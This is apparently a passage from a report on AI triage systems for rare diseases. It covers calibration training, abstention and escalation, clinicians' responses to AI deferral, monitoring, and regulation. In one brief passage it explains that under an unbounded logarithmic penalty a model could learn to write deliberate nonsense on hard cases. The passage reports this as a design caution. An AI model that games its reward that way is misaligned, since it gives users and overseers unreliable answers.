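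Other systems, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, order tests. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models order tests in several rounds for 300 published rare-disease cases. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 82% of them correctly. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on examples of this process raised its accuracy from 46% to 69%. In *RareLens*, Chen and colleagues had their combined system suggest confirmatory tests at the first visit, and its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 88.4% once results were available. Those results were already in the case records, so the increase shows the value of testing but not whether the system suggested the right tests.

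### Training a model to notice missing evidence

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models to recognise when a note doesn't support a firm diagnosis. Chest pain without a scan of the coronary arteries, for example, may leave a heart attack and Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a heart condition that resembles one, both possible. They built the training data as follows:

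1. Collect the official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system.
2. Mark the evidence for each criterion in real hospital notes.
3. Delete some of that evidence from half of the notes, and label those notes as uncertain.
4. Train a model to give the diagnosis, explain it, state whether it is uncertain and explain why.

ConfiDx is a set of four open-weight models trained on 17,057 notes covering 12 diseases. Before this training, the best model scored 5.7% at recognising uncertainty. Afterwards, the four scored 59% to 66%. On six diseases left out of training, the average rose from 4.6% to 47%, and on notes from another hospital it reached 50%.

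These percentages are probably the share of incomplete notes that the models caught, because if they measured overall accuracy, a model that called every note sufficient would have scored about 50%. If so, the published F1 scores imply that about three-quarters of the best model's warnings were correct on familiar diseases, but only about half on new ones, which is no better than random because half of the notes were incomplete. A hospital should ask how many false warnings ConfiDx gives before relying on it for diseases outside its training.

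That includes nearly all rare diseases. Zhou and colleagues excluded diseases without clear diagnostic criteria, and a disease known from a few case reports may not have any.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each answer and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the stated confidence has no effect on the score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of training makes calibration worse, and proposes subtracting a Brier penalty:

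reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it averages 0.36 points by stating 60% and 0.27 by stating 90%. Because the highest expected reward is *p*², the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

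The penalty needs an upper limit, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no limit. Under it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model could therefore learn to write nonsense on hard cases.

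The Brier reward has two weaknesses for rare diseases. It gives the model little incentive to learn them, because raising the chance of a right answer from 4% to 8% adds only 0.005 points to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 84% adds 0.066. It also doesn't teach the model to abstain. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*², which is never less than the 0 it would earn by abstaining, so the hospital would still need to set a confidence threshold for abstention.

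*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with little loss of accuracy on several question sets, including types the model had not trained on. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar reward, framed as a bet on the answer, to a medical system. Zaripova and colleagues describe that system as covering four abdominal diseases.

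### Probabilities without a written answer

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a list of options from a developer and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. TypeSafe has not published the details of its training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open imitation whose training samples one option according to the model's probabilities. The reward is 1 minus that option's probability if the option is right, and 0 minus its probability if it is wrong. On average, this training lowers the Brier score.

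*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Jev in September 2026. Its five authors, who work at the University of Pittsburgh, the Pratt Institute, Mount Sinai's medical school, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania, declare no relationship with TypeSafe and no external funding. The paper seems unfinished, because the declaration refers to a single "author" and a note on ethics still awaits confirmation.

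The evaluation used 135 decision points from CARE-Bench. At each point, the model chose between asking for information, self-care, routine care and urgent care. Jev came fourth of five models at choosing the action but had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.610. Assigning equal probabilities to all four actions would score 0.750. DeepSeek Flash (0.630) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.632) were close behind, and the paper doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. The other models ran with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum.

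Despite its Brier score, Jev asked for more information in only 3 of the 37 cases that required it. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 10. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged 36 of the 37 cases, but also 54 of the 98 that didn't need more information. A stricter threshold, set on other cases, gave a better balance, with 26 of the 37 flagged and 15 false alarms. Rewording the question changed 15 of the 135 decisions, so a hospital should settle on the wording before it sets the threshold.

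It is easy to ask any model, in a separate request, whether it has enough information. Jev took about 0.4 seconds per request, so even an emergency desk could add this step without much delay.

### Testing these methods on rare diseases

Researchers have tested both question-asking and *CausalOdyssey*'s evidence review on rare diseases. No one appears to have tested abstention prompts, ConfiDx, calibration rewards or Jev on these diseases.

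A hospital could test the system with matched versions of the same case, as Hu and colleagues recommend for premature closure in general. One version of the woman's note would include the childhood stomach pain and her father's swelling, and the system should suspect a rare disease. Another would leave both out, and the system should ask about earlier attacks or family history. A third note would describe a patient with hives who improved after an antihistamine, for whom more questions would waste time. Testers should record the system's confidence separately from its decision to answer, ask or abstain, and check whether its questions would have revealed the missing findings.

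## Passing uncertain cases to clinicians

When a triage system abstains, the clinician who takes over may not recognise the disease either. In the *RareLens* physician study, Chen and colleagues found that doctors working without AI flagged only 36.9% of patients with a rare disease. Escalation therefore works only if the case quickly reaches someone who can judge it, along with the information that led the system to abstain.

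### An escalation procedure

A hospital should write the procedure before it starts using the system. The time limits below are illustrations, not published standards.

| Trigger | Who receives the case | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger sign, such as a swollen airway, at any confidence | Senior emergency doctor | At once | The nurse calls the resuscitation team |
| Chance of a dangerous rare disease above the hospital's threshold | Emergency doctor, with a specialist on call | 15 minutes | A second doctor gets the alert, and the patient stays under observation |
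| Low confidence, or two systems disagree, about the specialty | Doctor in charge of referrals | One working day | The head of the department gets the case |
| Possible rare disease without urgent symptoms | Specialist in internal medicine or rare diseases | One week | A coordinator books an appointment |

The first trigger doesn't depend on the system's confidence, because a confident answer can be wrong. Ordinary software should apply this trigger so that the language model can't override it. Nurses and patients should also be able to escalate a case themselves. If the system crashes or returns no usable answer, the hospital should pass the case to a clinician.

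Each alert should go to one named person, who has to accept it, because opening a message doesn't show that anyone is acting on it. The system must never treat a lack of response as agreement. Until someone accepts the case, the patient should keep the highest urgency level under consideration, and the screen should show no treatment advice that staff might follow in the meantime.

The woman with the tight throat meets the first two triggers. The first alerts a doctor to protect her airway, even if the system gives an allergic reaction a 90% probability. But a doctor who receives only that alert may rely on allergy drugs, so the second alert has to mention hereditary angioedema.

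### A queue of 1,000 contacts a day

Suppose a hospital handles 1,000 contacts over ten hours, and a clinician needs six minutes on average to review a deferred case. The table compares deferral rates of 10% and 30%, using a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and variable review times.

| Deferral rate | Reviews per day | Review time per day | Clinicians on duty | Average wait | Patients waiting over 10 minutes |
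|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 hours | 2 | 2 minutes | 6 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 hours | 4 | 3 minutes | 29 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 hours | 5 | Under 1 minute | 3 |

At the 10% rate, one clinician would have just enough time on average, but any burst of cases would leave a backlog with no spare time to clear it. At the 30% rate, two clinicians would clear only 20 of the 30 cases that arrive each hour. By the end of the day, 100 patients would be waiting, and the last of them would wait five hours. Urgent cases therefore need their own queue.

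Most reviews will not involve a rare disease. If 1% of the contacts do, and the system defers all ten of those patients, they make up one in ten reviews at the lower rate and one in thirty at the higher rate. If reviewers recognised 36.9% of them, as unaided doctors did in the *RareLens* study, they would find about four of the ten. Raising the deferral rate helps only if the system then defers patients with rare diseases whom it missed at the lower rate.

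Some of the best results on ultra-rare diseases come from systems that mark only one answer in ten as confident. Applying this rule to every contact would send 900 patients a day to reviewers and take 90 hours of their time. Jiang and colleagues instead propose their system as an aid for specialists, who would see which answers are marked as confident and still make every decision.

### Telling clinicians that the system abstained

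Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral by assuming that clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and chose treatments.

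Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI was a conventional program trained on X-rays and clinical data, not a language model. The researchers selected 28 of its 135 predictions, on which it was right only 10% of the time. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see these predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" instead. The second group first had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction about the patient. The table covers only decisions about those 28 predictions.

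| Measure | No AI | Poor predictions shown | Poor predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the poor predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than when they had no AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not significant, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

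Clinicians also diagnosed absent conditions less often after a deferral (21%, compared with 27% without AI). The two changes suggest that they became more reluctant to diagnose the condition in question, not worse at recognising it. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't indicate this. Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. The predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn attention to other conditions, or the deferral may have made the case seem harder and so changed how clinicians reasoned. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

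The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference. The conditions were also common, and the clinicians answered an online survey without the time pressure of real patients. The effect could be larger for rare diseases, because a clinician who has never seen the disease may need a prompt to think of it.

Staff with shorter training may be more easily misled. When the poor predictions were shown, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians. The study was too small to test this difference, but the difference matters for triage because nurses are often the first to use the system.

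### A list without a confidence mark

For deferred patients, Jiang and colleagues propose showing the clinician an unmarked list of candidate diseases, which would still include a rare disease that the system had found but could not recommend. They did not test this display on clinicians.

The list could do harm because its first entry would usually be wrong. The phenotype ranker's first candidate was right in 19.2% of the ultra-rare cases where its lead over the second was too narrow for an endorsement, compared with 81.0% of the endorsed cases. In the respiratory study, poor predictions raised the rate of false diagnoses from 27% to 43%. Clinicians might also read the missing endorsement as a warning against every disease on the list.

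A better display would probably show why the system deferred. For the woman with the tight throat, it could list allergic reaction, drug-induced swelling and hereditary angioedema, with the findings for and against each, including her lack of hives and the failed antihistamine. It would also include a note that nobody has asked about earlier attacks, and that the deferral is not evidence against any of the three. A hospital could compare this display with a bare deferral message and with no AI, using both rare and common cases and counting missed diagnoses separately from false ones.

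### How often advice helps or misleads

The *RareLens* physician study involved 23 physicians from 10 hospitals and 1,287 cases, 371 of them rare diseases. Two physicians assessed each case, one alone and one with access to the system. The second formed a first impression, could then open the system's output, and made a final decision. The table's figures for patients without a rare disease are calculated from the published rates.

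| Who decided | Rare-disease patients flagged | Other patients correctly left unflagged | Rare-disease patients flagged and then given the right disease in a top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 36.9% | About 93% | 7.0% |
| Physicians with RareLens | 56.9% | About 93% | 32.4% |
| RareLens alone | 78.4% | At most 85% | 52.3% |

The advice clearly helped, but the assisted physicians still flagged about 80 fewer rare-disease patients than RareLens did alone. They also raised at least 75 fewer false alarms. Rare diseases are much less common in an ordinary clinic than in this study, so avoiding false alarms would matter more there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the hospital should leave the decision to RareLens.

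Chen and colleagues report that assistance corrected 49.8% of the physicians' wrong screening decisions and made 7.3% of their right ones wrong. Because physicians alone were right far more often than wrong, these rates correspond to roughly 150 decisions corrected and 70 made wrong. That is a ratio of about two to one, although the ratio of the percentages is about seven to one. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the advice, because different physicians made the assisted and unassisted decisions on each case.

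The benefit may have been limited because physicians saw the system's answer only after forming their own opinion. Physicians may not revise their opinion enough at that point, and some may distrust AI advice that conflicts with it. The study did not measure either effect. Showing the output first might lead physicians to accept correct advice more often, but it could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

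In a smaller study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (October 2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 158 unpublished hospital records covering nine rare blood diseases. The best model, o1-preview, included the right diagnosis among ten candidates in 70.3% of cases. The researchers then gave 28 physicians five cases each. The physicians diagnosed each case three times: from the record, after seeing ten candidates from ChatGPT-o1, and after reading the model's reasoning.

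Recently trained physicians and senior doctors from other fields improved significantly after seeing the candidate list. The haematologists, who had done better from the start, did not, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Reading the model's reasoning brought no further significant gain. These results give some support to showing non-specialists a candidate list. However, every patient had a rare blood disease, so the study can't show how often a list would raise false suspicions.

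When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers were far more likely to stay at the same level or get worse (odds ratio 45.9, 95% interval 6.2 to 5,868). The wide interval probably means that hardly anyone improved without the right diagnosis on the list, which is unsurprising because the list couldn't supply it. The ratio also combines unchanged and worse answers, so it doesn't show how often a wrong list led a physician to abandon a right answer.

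Physicians rated the wrong lists as much less useful, but they gave those ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they could recognise a bad list in time. Reading the model's reasoning didn't protect them either, since the odds ratio was 54.2 after they read it.

### Patients who never get the mark

Some patients are less likely than others to get an answer that the system endorses as confident. Jiang and colleagues' ranker endorsed no answers for the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, although it was right for 19.4% of them, almost as often as for some patients with longer records. About 42 patients therefore had a right answer that the system could not endorse.

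This happens because the margin tends to grow with the number of findings, so the mark partly reflects how much staff wrote down. This puts patients at a disadvantage if they are at a first visit, see a generalist, or are in a health system that doesn't record findings in detail. If clinicians take a missing mark as evidence against a disease, these patients will also bear most of the harm.

Correcting the scores for the content of the record reduces this dependence, but it also lowers accuracy among the most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases from 81.0% to 70.7% at best. About three in ten endorsed answers would then be wrong, instead of two in ten. A hospital that accepts this loss of accuracy would still have to check that more patients with short records receive the mark, and that their endorsed answers are right about as often as other patients'.

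A simpler step is to separate two reasons for a missing mark. If the record is too short to judge, the nurse should collect more findings, but if several diseases fit equally well, the patient needs a specialist or a test. The hospital should also report how often patients receive the mark, broken down by record length, clinic and language, because a good overall rate can hide a group that never gets it.

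### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

Confirmed diagnoses come too late to serve as the main safety check. Some take more than five years, and by then the hospital will probably have replaced the model. The hospital therefore needs earlier signals, even though they are less reliable.

| When | Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Deferral rate, response times, unanswered alerts | Overload, or a change in the model or the patients | No information about accuracy |
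| At every update | The same test cases, run again | Changes in answers or confidence | The set may not resemble current patients |
| Every week | Second review of a sample of answers | Errors that staff accepted | The reviewer may miss the disease too |
| After weeks or months | Return visits, failed treatments, referral outcomes | Likely missed diagnoses | Patients may go elsewhere |
| After years | Results from genetic laboratories and disease registries | Confirmed errors | Some patients never get a diagnosis |

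The daily figures show changes quickly. With 7,000 contacts a week and a usual deferral rate of 10%, chance alone would rarely move the weekly rate by more than one percentage point, so a rise to 12% is a good reason to look for a cause. Chen and colleagues warn that changes in the underlying models can alter performance over time, so a hospital should ask its supplier for notice of every update.

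A random audit is poor at detecting missed rare diseases. If 1% of patients have one, a weekly sample of 50 answers will include such a patient about once every two weeks on average. Even if the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could be almost 6%. The hospital should therefore add a targeted sample of patients who came back with the same symptoms, did not respond to treatment or saw several specialists. It should report the two samples separately, because the targeted one will contain more errors than the random one.

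Second reviewers should give their own answer before seeing the system's. Otherwise they may repeat its mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Referral outcomes can mislead in a similar way, because a clinic that accepts "allergy" from the referral letter and never tests for anything else will record the system's diagnosis even if it is wrong. Patients whose cases are passed to clinicians may also get more tests than other patients, so a hospital that counts only confirmed diagnoses will miss errors in the cases nobody checked.

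The hospital should also decide in advance when to stop automatic answers. It could do so after a missed airway emergency, or when cases wait for review longer than the time limit. Staff would then return to ordinary triage until someone finds the cause.

### Current rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The article calls this a fragile safeguard because it assumes that busy clinicians can reliably find errors made by complex systems. The physician studies give good reason to doubt that they can do so for rare diseases.

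In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs a 2016 law excludes from that definition. The guidance, issued in January, replaces the 2022 version and interprets four legal criteria for exclusion (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). One criterion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (reproduced in Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

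Software that supports time-critical decisions is likely to remain a device, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, which adds that the FDA highlights clinicians' tendency to over-rely on software, especially under time pressure. Tools for patients and caregivers are also generally devices, as CITI Program explains. The system that assesses the woman with the tight throat would therefore need to meet device rules. A tool that suggests a specialty to a doctor at a routine visit might be exempt, but one that books the referral with no clinician involved would not satisfy the review criterion.

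The law firm Katten says the guidance calls for relevant information about the patient and other known and unknown factors, so that the clinician can apply independent judgement. Missing findings and the reason for deferring a case would fit that description. But the criteria for exemption don't require calibration, so answers given with 90% confidence could be wrong half the time without breaching them.

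The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Developers must design a triage system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, override its outputs and stop it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system in use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so hospitals need to check which date applies.

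European device law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an outside body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Since June 2025, rules for Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use more actively and to report serious incidents. To do this for a triage system, a manufacturer will need hospitals to report the errors their audits find.
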